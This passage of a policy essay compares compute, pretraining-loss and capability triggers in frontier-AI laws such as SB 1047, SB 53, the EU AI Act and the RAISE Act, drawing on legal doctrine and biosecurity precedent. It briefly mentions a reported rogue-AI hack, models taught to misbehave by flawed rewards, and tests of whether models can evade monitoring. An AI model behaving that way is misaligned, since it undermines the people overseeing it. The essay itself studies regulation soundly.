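By December 2026, 30 months later, this comes to about 10^25 operations. Developers would have had to make a similar calculation before training, and those with different estimates of progress could have reached different answers. A doubling time of six months, for example, gives about 3 × 10^24.

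The state assembly removed the clause after opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation. In the final version, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. (A separate clause applied to expensive fine-tuning of a covered model.) At the time, the cost condition excluded almost nothing, because a training run of that size cost more than $100 million. But once computing prices had halved, a run that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost $75 million, and the bill would not cover a model trained then, even though it was just as capable.

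The May version would have covered capable models even if they needed little compute. The final version would have excluded models that needed a lot of compute but were cheap to train. It would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute. The bill would have applied an open standard to models that met both conditions, barring developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

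Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation, or whether the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks".

### The European presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act starts with a capability test. A general-purpose model belongs in the Act's strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

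The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations creates a rebuttable presumption, as a blood alcohol level of 0.08% does in California's impaired-driving offense. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notice that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

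Crossing the numeric threshold creates a presumption about capability, but the developer has to rebut it with an argument about risk. Showing that a model is mediocre at biology may not be enough, since systemic risk also includes serious harm to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Below 10^25, the Act presumes nothing. The Commission may still designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the strictest class. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

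1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the amount of training compute
4. the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
5. results on benchmarks and other evaluations
6. reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
7. the number of registered end users

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so it resembles California's list of factors for a reasonable speed. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

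The standard for "high impact capabilities" also rises as the most advanced models improve, so it only partly tracks danger. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 may fall well short of the leading models of 2029 while remaining just as helpful with the pathogen.

The number stays the same unless the Commission changes it, which it can do by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. In July 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the number and adding a rebuttal mechanism, presumably easier to use than the exceptional route in Article 52.

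LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

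### Tiers behind the European threshold

Once a model is in the strictest class, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice explains how, and it uses capability thresholds. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as its tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached.

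Under that last requirement, a developer whose model passes the highest tier has to write a new one before the next model makes the existing list useless. Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing.

The Code does not specify the tiers or the size of the margin. It names four risks that every signatory must consider. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the Code describes it partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Two developers could both comply and place their first biological tier at very different levels. A signatory may also use alternative risk criteria instead of tiers where they suit a risk better.

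The European process therefore begins with a number. The developer can then argue about risk, and must then write its own capability thresholds under the AI Office's supervision.

### California, New York and the federal proposals

California's current law, SB 53, begins with numerical thresholds that nobody can rebut. According to National Law Review's summary, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

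The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition, which covers any developer that has started a training run and "intends to use" the necessary compute in it. The definition can therefore apply before there is any capability to measure.

The second stage concerns capability. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law describes this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also lists the ways a model could cause the incident, including by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer decides what level of capability would create such a risk.

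California legislators considered giving capability a larger role. A July 2025 committee analysis for the state Assembly describes amendments that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded one. A September analysis for the Assembly describes a narrower bill, after amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold and merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". Annual recommendations to the legislature also replaced the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered.

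New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As first passed in 2025, it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that open-ended duty and brought the act close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

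Crossing the numeric threshold does not bring everything a developer does under the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover that summer's OpenAI hack. In November, a state report proposed going further. The state would set baseline standards itself and could cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators would then have to define a threshold for automated research, and they would face the same problems of baseline and cause that Anthropic did.

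The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses a different kind of early trigger. It would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. These traits provide a safety margin defined in words, since the ban would start at an ability that comes before the feared one. The risk is that it would ban a very large number of systems that don't pose the feared danger, an objection *Reason* magazine made in November in the headline "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...".

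### Three models under seven definitions

Three imaginary models, all trained in 2026, show how much depends on the join.

- Alder is a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $300 million. It is weak in biology and has no other dangerous ability.
- Hazel is a general-purpose model with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. It can substantially help non-experts make a biological weapon.
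- Rowan works only with biological sequences. It has seven billion parameters and took 10^24 operations to train.

The developer of each has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Text | Alder | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, words | No | Yes | No, too small and too narrow |
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder | Yes | No | Yes, above 10^23 |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, by expected performance | No |
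| SB 1047, final | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes, unless rebutted | Probably not, because it is not general-purpose |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | No | No |

Only the qualitative definition in the executive order covers Hazel because of its abilities in biology. The May version of SB 1047 would cover it for its general ability, and the EU covers it because its training took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold. If training had taken 8 × 10^24 operations, the EU would cover Hazel only if the Commission noticed it and designated it.

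Alder is the least dangerous of the three, yet every numeric definition covers it. Under SB 53 that mistake does fairly little harm, because the developer applies its own thresholds, finds that Alder is below them and publishes a summary of its assessment. Failing to cover Hazel is worse, because the developer has no legal duty to assess the model and may never discover what it can do.

This remains true even if the same company made both models. Alder would make the company a large frontier developer, but SB 53 requires a framework only for a developer's frontier models, and Hazel is not one. The company might test Hazel anyway under its voluntary policy.

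Rowan falls outside nearly all the definitions because they either assume a general-purpose model or set the number too high. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but only as a factor in judging general-purpose models. The executive order's separate limit of 10^23 is the only rule in the table that covers a specialized biology model. Because that limit is based only on compute, it would also cover a model of the same size that designs harmless industrial enzymes.

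### How numbers go stale

The United States has tried to regulate computing by a fixed number before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which raising the limit could not fix. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years after that.

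The paper argues that compute thresholds are prone to the same decay, because a rule built on a proxy for a proxy can easily stop serving its purpose. A developer might also respond to the rule by designing its training runs to finish just below 10^26 operations. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A numeric threshold can become too low or too high over time, depending on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the few most advanced models, 10^25 becomes too low and covers too many models as more developers pass it, which is the French and German complaint. If it is meant to identify models above a fixed level of danger, 10^26 becomes too high as algorithms improve, which is why Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for American law.

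Regulators can update a number faster than legislators can, but they aren't always fast. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed change, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the change takes effect. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department waived a 30-day wait for a rule restricting exports of AI chips to China.

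Agencies also have less freedom than they once did to turn a statute's words into numbers. In 2010, the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor" in an energy law to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court would now decide for itself which reading fits the statute better.

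The same dispute could arise over AI. Suppose a federal law used the May 2024 wording of SB 1047, and an agency announced that 10^25 operations now counted as the equivalent of 10^26. A developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations could sue. LawAI's paper predicts that such challenges will succeed more often than before, unless Congress has explicitly authorized the agency to set the number. Even an explicit power to change the number might not let the agency replace compute with a different measure.

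### Kaplan's evidence

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies limit themselves by a measure called pretraining loss. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

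凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. If so, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could eventually apply to none of its new models.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, though, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. In that case the threshold would still cover the strongest models and, through them, the company. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer techniques could produce a similar model with about 10^26. If he is right, a developer could match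 Fable 5's ability with about the threshold amount of computation within about a year of the original.

Counting more of the training would not close the gap. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figures already include reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of its first training stage, so a lower loss is better. A law could use it instead of compute, and unlike compute it takes account of improved algorithms. But it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable. Kaplan's examples compare the loss with a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

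| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only within each company. For OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability test. The capability scores are not perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones.

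In November, METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, but it found no matching acceleration in capability scores. Researchers do not agree on why. A law that set a limit on loss would therefore rely on a relationship between loss and capability that has already changed once.

Kaplan also argues that a loss limit would be easy to game. A developer could change how it ends pretraining so that the loss looks worse, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose little money. A developer could look worse on a test of finished models only by selling a worse product or lying about the result. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

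Anthropic has an interest in this argument because a loss limit proposed by its main competitor would constrain Anthropic's research. But the OpenAI figures in the table support the same conclusion as the Claude figures. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. The proposal loses the main advantage of a single number, which is that everyone can see whether a developer has crossed it.

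### The case for keeping a number

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after the veto of SB 1047, argues that a number that measures danger badly may still be useful for deciding which models to test. Regulators would require dangerous-capability evaluations for every model above a compute threshold, and restrict a model only if the evaluations found dangerous capabilities. Without a threshold, they would have to require tests of every new model, which large companies could afford much more easily than startups. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. If developers had to run one for each of a thousand models a year, they would spend $1.9 billion, nearly all of it on models that nobody had reason to think were dangerous.

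The alternatives to compute have problems as a first filter. The number of users is known only after release, too late to prevent an early attack. LawAI's paper describes another option based on American chemicals law, under which regulators keep a list of known substances and treat all others as new. Under a similar rule for AI, models would leave the regulated class once officials understood them. But officials would need a way to judge whether a new model was really unfamiliar, and might end up using compute to do so.

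A simple calculation shows where such a filter should sit. If a test costs T and reliably finds the danger, and overlooking a dangerous model costs M, the test is worth its price whenever the chance p that the model is dangerous satisfies

p > T / M

If a test costs $2 million and the potential loss is $10 billion, the break-even chance of that loss is 1 in 5,000. A regulator would want to set the compute threshold low enough that models below it carry less risk than that. It may be safe to assume this of a model trained with a thousandth of the compute of the leading ones, but after Kaplan's disclosure, it plainly isn't for a model just below 10^26 operations in 2026.

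The *Transformer* article relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It said that systems like o1 could weaken this link and suggested adding a clause for models of similar capability, as SB 1047 once had, though it called this "a bit of a fudge". It also envisaged a threshold that rose slowly over time. The Claude figures instead suggest a lower threshold for any law meant to find dangerous abilities, at least if meeting the first stage costs developers little.

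A lower compute threshold also draws opposition. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The warning is somewhat persuasive for a law that uses compute alone, since training at that scale gets cheaper every year. It is less persuasive if the bill keeps the condition in Anthropic's June proposal that a developer must also exceed a limit on AI revenue or research spending.

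Legislators could also apply the number to companies instead of models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it on experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A law could require any developer whose total research compute or spending passed a set amount to test every new model of significant general ability. Hazel's developer would then have to test Hazel. The law still would not cover a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's published model, or most makers of specialized biology models unless it had a separate entry for them.

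The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions as due by January 1, 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. The recommendations must reflect technological developments, which is a reason to change the 10^26 threshold. But the criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also favor simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A capability trigger meets all of these criteria poorly, so the department has more reason to recommend a different number, or a count for the whole company, than a test of what each model can do. The legislature would have to pass a new statute to adopt the recommendation.

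## The arguments for calling these triggers rules or standards

The laws now in force mostly put a number first and leave the capability test to a later stage. There are at least four answers to whether that test works like a rule or a standard:

- The rule view: a capability trigger is a rule, because lawmakers name the capability in advance.
- The standard view: it is a standard, because nobody can apply it without judging the baseline, the testing effort and the proof.
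- The protocol view: it is a rule only relative to a test protocol, and discretion passes to whoever writes the protocol.
- The hardening view: it begins as a standard and turns into a rule as protocols, guidance and precedents accumulate.

LawAI's paper on defining frontier models comes close to the standard view, and Schuett and colleagues recommend an approach close to the hardening view. Nobody seems to have argued for the rule view or the protocol view in full, so both are reconstructions from work written for other purposes.

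### The rule view

The argument has three premises:

1. A norm is a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act.
2. A capability trigger names the dangerous ability, and often the people it might help, before anyone trains the model.
3. All that remains is to find out whether a particular model has that ability, which is a question of fact.

Anthropic designed its first policy in this spirit, and describes the central principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", under which a model that exceeded a certain level would require stricter safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about the latest rewrite, Holden Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy.

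The third premise has some force, because poor evidence does not turn a rule into a standard. A ban on killing is still a rule when a jury cannot work out who the killer was. A defender of the rule view can likewise treat slow and noisy laboratory trials as a problem of proof.

The best objection is that lawmakers can name an ability without specifying how much of it counts. Two certifiers could know everything about a model, including exactly how many novices would succeed with and without it, and still disagree about whether the trigger applies. Their disagreement would then be about what the law means. Suppose both know that Larch, the imaginary model in the earlier example, raises a graduate's chance of success by ten percentage points. One may consider that "significant" and the other may not, and no experiment could settle the matter. If the clause required "ten percentage points or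 more", they would agree.

The view that these triggers are rules is therefore right about some of them but wrong about "significantly help". Even a detailed clause can still be a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone decides what it requires. Anthropic's clause on novel weapons is detailed, with four footnotes, but the certifier still has to decide what it takes to substitute for an expert.

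### The standard view

Those who call the trigger a standard accept Kaplow's test of timing but deny that the trigger qualifies as a rule under it. To apply the trigger, a certifier needs a baseline, a level of testing effort and a level of proof. Reasonable people choose these differently, and their choices change whether the same model meets the trigger. If these choices aren't specified in the legal text, the certifier makes them after the developer has trained the model, so the trigger gets its content after the fact, as a standard does.

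*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes a narrower version of this argument. Drafters can list specific, objective criteria for a capability, or describe it in general terms and leave the evaluation "to the discretion of future interpreters". In the paper's view, general terms are more typical of statutes. It also concludes that nobody can determine objectively and with high certainty whether a model shows the "high levels of performance" that Executive Order 14110 described.

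The best practical evidence is how Anthropic has revised its policy. The 2023 version relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It explained that preset tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current level.

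The 2026 rewrite made the same change to the safeguards. Earlier versions listed the controls that each AI Safety Level required. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and recommends instead that a developer make "a strong argument" about the remaining risk. For automated research, the argument should show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Whoever judges the argument decides how strong it must be.

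This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the "strong argument" concerns what a developer should do after its model crosses a threshold, while the 2024 change concerned how to tell whether it had crossed one. Anthropic also benefits from flexibility, since a fixed list of expensive controls could have delayed its products. It may have given up rules partly because they were costly to follow, not only because they were hard to write.

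The best objection to calling these triggers standards is that they exclude many of the factors a court would weigh under a duty of reasonable care. A model's medical uses and the cost of better filters, for example, do not affect whether the model *can* help a novice make a weapon. The certifier can decide how much help is enough, as under a standard, but has much less freedom to consider other factors.

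A defender can answer that the exclusion works only if the certifier follows it, and that Anthropic departed from the wording of its own novel-weapons clause in April 2026. That answer is more persuasive about a company interpreting its own policy than about a court, which would have to justify departing from the text.

### The protocol view

Two certifiers who follow the same protocol, with the same tasks, token budget, scoring and pass mark, will nearly always agree about a model, but they will often disagree without one. The legal clause is the same in both cases, so on the protocol view the protocol makes the trigger a rule. Whoever chose the tasks and the pass mark also decided which models count as dangerous, and so holds the discretion that the certifier would otherwise have. The argument combines Schauer's idea that rules allocate power with the claim that a capability exists only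 relative to the effort spent eliciting it.

A capability trigger is hard to classify as a rule or a standard when the test protocol and the clause disagree. Suppose a model scores below the pass mark, and a month later three students use it to make a toxin that they could not have made alone. If the protocol controls, the law is a test-score rule, and its words about capability only explain why the legislature wanted the test. If the words control, the protocol is only evidence, and the certifier has to exercise judgment in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

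Drafters can compromise by having the test result create a rebuttable presumption, as the EU does with compute, but they then have to specify what would rebut it. The protocol view is better as advice to drafters than as a description of existing triggers, because most of those have no binding protocol.

### The cost of writing the test

Kaplow compares rules and standards by cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers must work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to apply, because the parties and the courts must work out its content in each case. A rule is therefore more attractive the more often people will use it.

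Some invented figures show how this applies to AI. Suppose a protocol costs $20 million to write and $0.5 million to apply to each model, while a worded standard costs $2 million to write and $3 million to apply. For *n* models, the costs in millions of dollars are

protocol = 20 + 0.5n

standard = 2 + 3n

These are equal when 2.5n = 18, or n = 7.2. The standard is slightly cheaper for seven models, and the protocol is cheaper for eight or more.

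| Models assessed | Protocol | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $22.5 million | $17 million |
| 7 | $23.5 million | $23 million |
| 8 | $24 million | $26 million |
| 20 | $30 million | $62 million |

The result changes if the protocol goes out of date. Suppose certifiers assess five models a year for four years. If the first protocol lasted all four years, it would cost $32 million less than the standard. If experts had to rewrite it every year at full price, the protocol would cost $90 million, compared with $62 million for the standard. It would then be cheaper than the standard only if certifiers assessed at least about eight models a year. At five models a year, the protocol would still be cheaper if each update cost less than about $10.7 million. Drafters would therefore benefit from designing protocols whose parts they can replace separately.

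A standard can also become cheaper with use. If each decision cost a fifth less than the one before, the total cost of the standard would never exceed $17 million, however many models there were, and the protocol would never become the cheaper option. This saving depends on old decisions remaining useful for new models.

Traffic police apply a speed limit to millions of drivers, which easily justifies the work of writing it. Far fewer companies build leading AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Each may release several models a year, so a shared national protocol could still be applied often enough to justify the work of writing it, and an international one could do so more easily.

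The comparison leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could exceed all the other costs. If a protocol raised the chance of overlooking a $10 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it would add $20 million in expected losses, as much as the protocol cost to write. But if certifiers were more likely to overlook the danger when using their own judgment, the protocol would reduce expected losses.

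### Fair notice

Testers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until after training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that capability definitions are therefore hard to use for regulating development, though they could still govern release. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some capabilities may be "fundamentally indeterminate" until training ends, and perhaps afterward.

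Suppose a law requires developers to protect a model against theft if it can significantly help someone make a weapon. A thief could copy the model on the last day of training, before anyone had tested it for this ability. A cautious developer would therefore protect every large model from the start and might spend money needlessly, while a less cautious one might break the law without realizing it.

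In the United States, courts may also strike down a penal law as unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. California drivers argued that the blood-alcohol limit was too vague because they could not sense when they had crossed it. The state's supreme court rejected the argument in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), reasoning in part that people who have drunk enough to be near the limit have warning of the danger. The developer of a very large model has a similar warning but, unlike drivers, has no fixed numeric limit to go by.

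A closer comparison is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law. The law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of each crime, estimate its risk and then decide how much risk was enough. A certifier applying "significantly help" must similarly imagine a typical novice and decide how much help is enough.

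The comparison has limits. In *Johnson*, the court didn't question laws that apply terms like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did, and AI testers likewise work with an actual model. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil and economic regulation than in criminal law. A law like SB 53, which carries civil penalties, is therefore safer from a vagueness challenge than a criminal ban on dangerous capabilities would be.

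Drafters could avoid most of the problem by starting the duty only when a certifier notifies the developer, who would then face no penalty for earlier conduct. But no safeguards would be required until the certifier had finished its work.

### Who may fill in the details

If Congress wrote "significantly help" into a statute, an agency might issue a protocol that defined it as a gain of ten percentage points. A developer whose model produced a gain of eleven could then sue, arguing that eleven points is not significant. Since *Loper Bright*, the judge would follow the agency's interpretation only as far as he or she found it persuasive. A judge with no background in biology or AI could therefore make the final decision on a technical threshold.

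Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain the development of AI. According to LawAI's paper, her prediction probably overstates the ruling's effect, because Congress can still explicitly direct an agency to define a term. Agencies without such an instruction may regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits.

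A very broad direction could raise a different problem under the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress may delegate its power to make law. Congress currently need only provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in the details. If a majority adopted that test, a token budget would probably count as a detail, but deciding how much help makes a model dangerous looks more like a policy decision, so Congress might have to write part of the protocol itself.

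### The hardening view

The hardening view rests on three premises:

1. Certifiers will apply the trigger many times.
2. They will give reasons that later certifiers can follow.
3. Models and tests will change slowly enough for old decisions to fit new cases.

If all three hold, a phrase like "significantly help" gradually acquires a fixed meaning. California's drunk-driving law is an encouraging example, since it went from "intoxicated person" in 1913 to a numerical limit in 1981. But that took 68 years, and alcohol's potency stayed the same throughout, whereas AI models are becoming more capable.

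Schuett and colleagues recommend, rather than predict, a similar path from principles to rules for AI regulation. Regulators would supervise companies closely while urgently building their own expertise, and some requirements could be rules from the outset. Regulation would start mostly with principles because specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes, although they give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce.

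Schuett and colleagues base their proposal on seven assumptions. Three are about safety knowledge: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. Three are about oversight: developers' incentives differ from the public interest, regulators have limited expertise and information, but regulators are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

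The assumptions about oversight conflict, because close supervision requires expertise that regulators lack. Even METR's experienced evaluators produced a wide range of estimates in their study of Anthropic's pace. An official with less access might accept the company's account, and would then learn little that could inform a later rule.

The proposal also fits safeguards better than triggers. A company that knows a law covers it can discuss with its regulator what "safe and secure" means. If the trigger itself is vague, the company may not know whether it has a regulator.

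Anthropic hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time", which is the hardening view in brief. But its own policy mostly became less specific from 2023 to 2026, moving from preset tests and lists of controls toward arguments. The third premise seems to be the weak one, because new models and better tests kept making the old details obsolete.

### Dual-use biology as a precedent

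American policy on risky biological research offers a longer test of the hardening view. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. According to COGR, an association of American research institutions, a 2024 federal policy defined it as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated to provide" knowledge or products that people could misuse with little or no modification. Applying this definition, like applying a capability trigger, requires someone to judge what something would enable other people to do, often before it exists.

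The drafters used lists to narrow that forecast. Case Western Reserve University's *Review additional details about May 6, 2025, changes to DURC/PEPP policy* describes two categories. One combined listed agents and toxins with nine kinds of experimental outcome, and the other covered pathogens with pandemic potential and four outcomes. Checking whether a virus was on a list took little judgment, but predicting an experiment's effect on it could take a great deal.

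Scientists made the first decision about their own work. The University of Michigan's *U-M Implementation of the USG DURC-PEPP Policy* describes the steps at one university. The lead researcher answered questions on a proposal form and, if the work might be covered, completed a self-assessment. A university committee called an institutional review entity then decided whether the policy applied. If it did, the researcher and the committee prepared an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks, which the federal funding agency had to approve. The researcher also had to keep checking the work as it went on.

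Each institution set up its own committee, so different people could review the same experiment at different universities. There seems to be no public comparison of their decisions, so it is unknown whether practice became uniform. The policy gave little reason to expect uniformity. COGR notes that it required institutions to publish their review processes, but other committees could not learn from those how a committee had decided a difficult case.

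The wording did not become tighter over time either. A 2017 policy covered pathogens that were "likely" to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. The 2024 version covered work "reasonably anticipated" to produce such a pathogen, and COGR described the older process as much narrower in scope. Reviewers therefore had to judge more cases by a looser test.

They also had little time to develop precedents. The 2024 policy replaced three others, from 2012, 2014 and 2017, and was due to take effect in May 2025. In 2025, President Trump ordered funding agencies to pause or review certain experiments that give pathogens new properties, and to write new policies. The resulting policy, released in July 2026, supersedes all earlier federal policies on this research, according to Colorado State University's *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)*. The university expects that it will have to review all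 its life-science research.

The new policy is more rule-like in some respects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of research. These include reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. A single independent board will replace the funding agencies as reviewer, which could make decisions more consistent.

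In other respects the policy is vaguer. It seems to apply to all pathogens rather than only those on a list, and scientists complain that they cannot easily tell in advance whether an experiment would violate it. If they get it wrong, they could lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules.

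Forty projects that agencies paused in 2025 will remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which may settle some of these questions.

After 14 years, American policy on dual-use research had not become steadily more definite. Where it did, the change came from the White House replacing the policy rather than from reviewers building up precedents. This counts against the idea that a vague trigger becomes a rule merely through use. It counts less against the idea that legislators can deliberately make a trigger more definite, as California's did by rewriting the law in stages. California's legislators also had a measurable substance to regulate, whereas biologists predicting what an experiment will do have nothing comparable to measure.

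### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by applying the law to large AI developers, whatever their models can do. Their illustrative clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company can check its spending much more easily than it can predict how a model will affect a novice.

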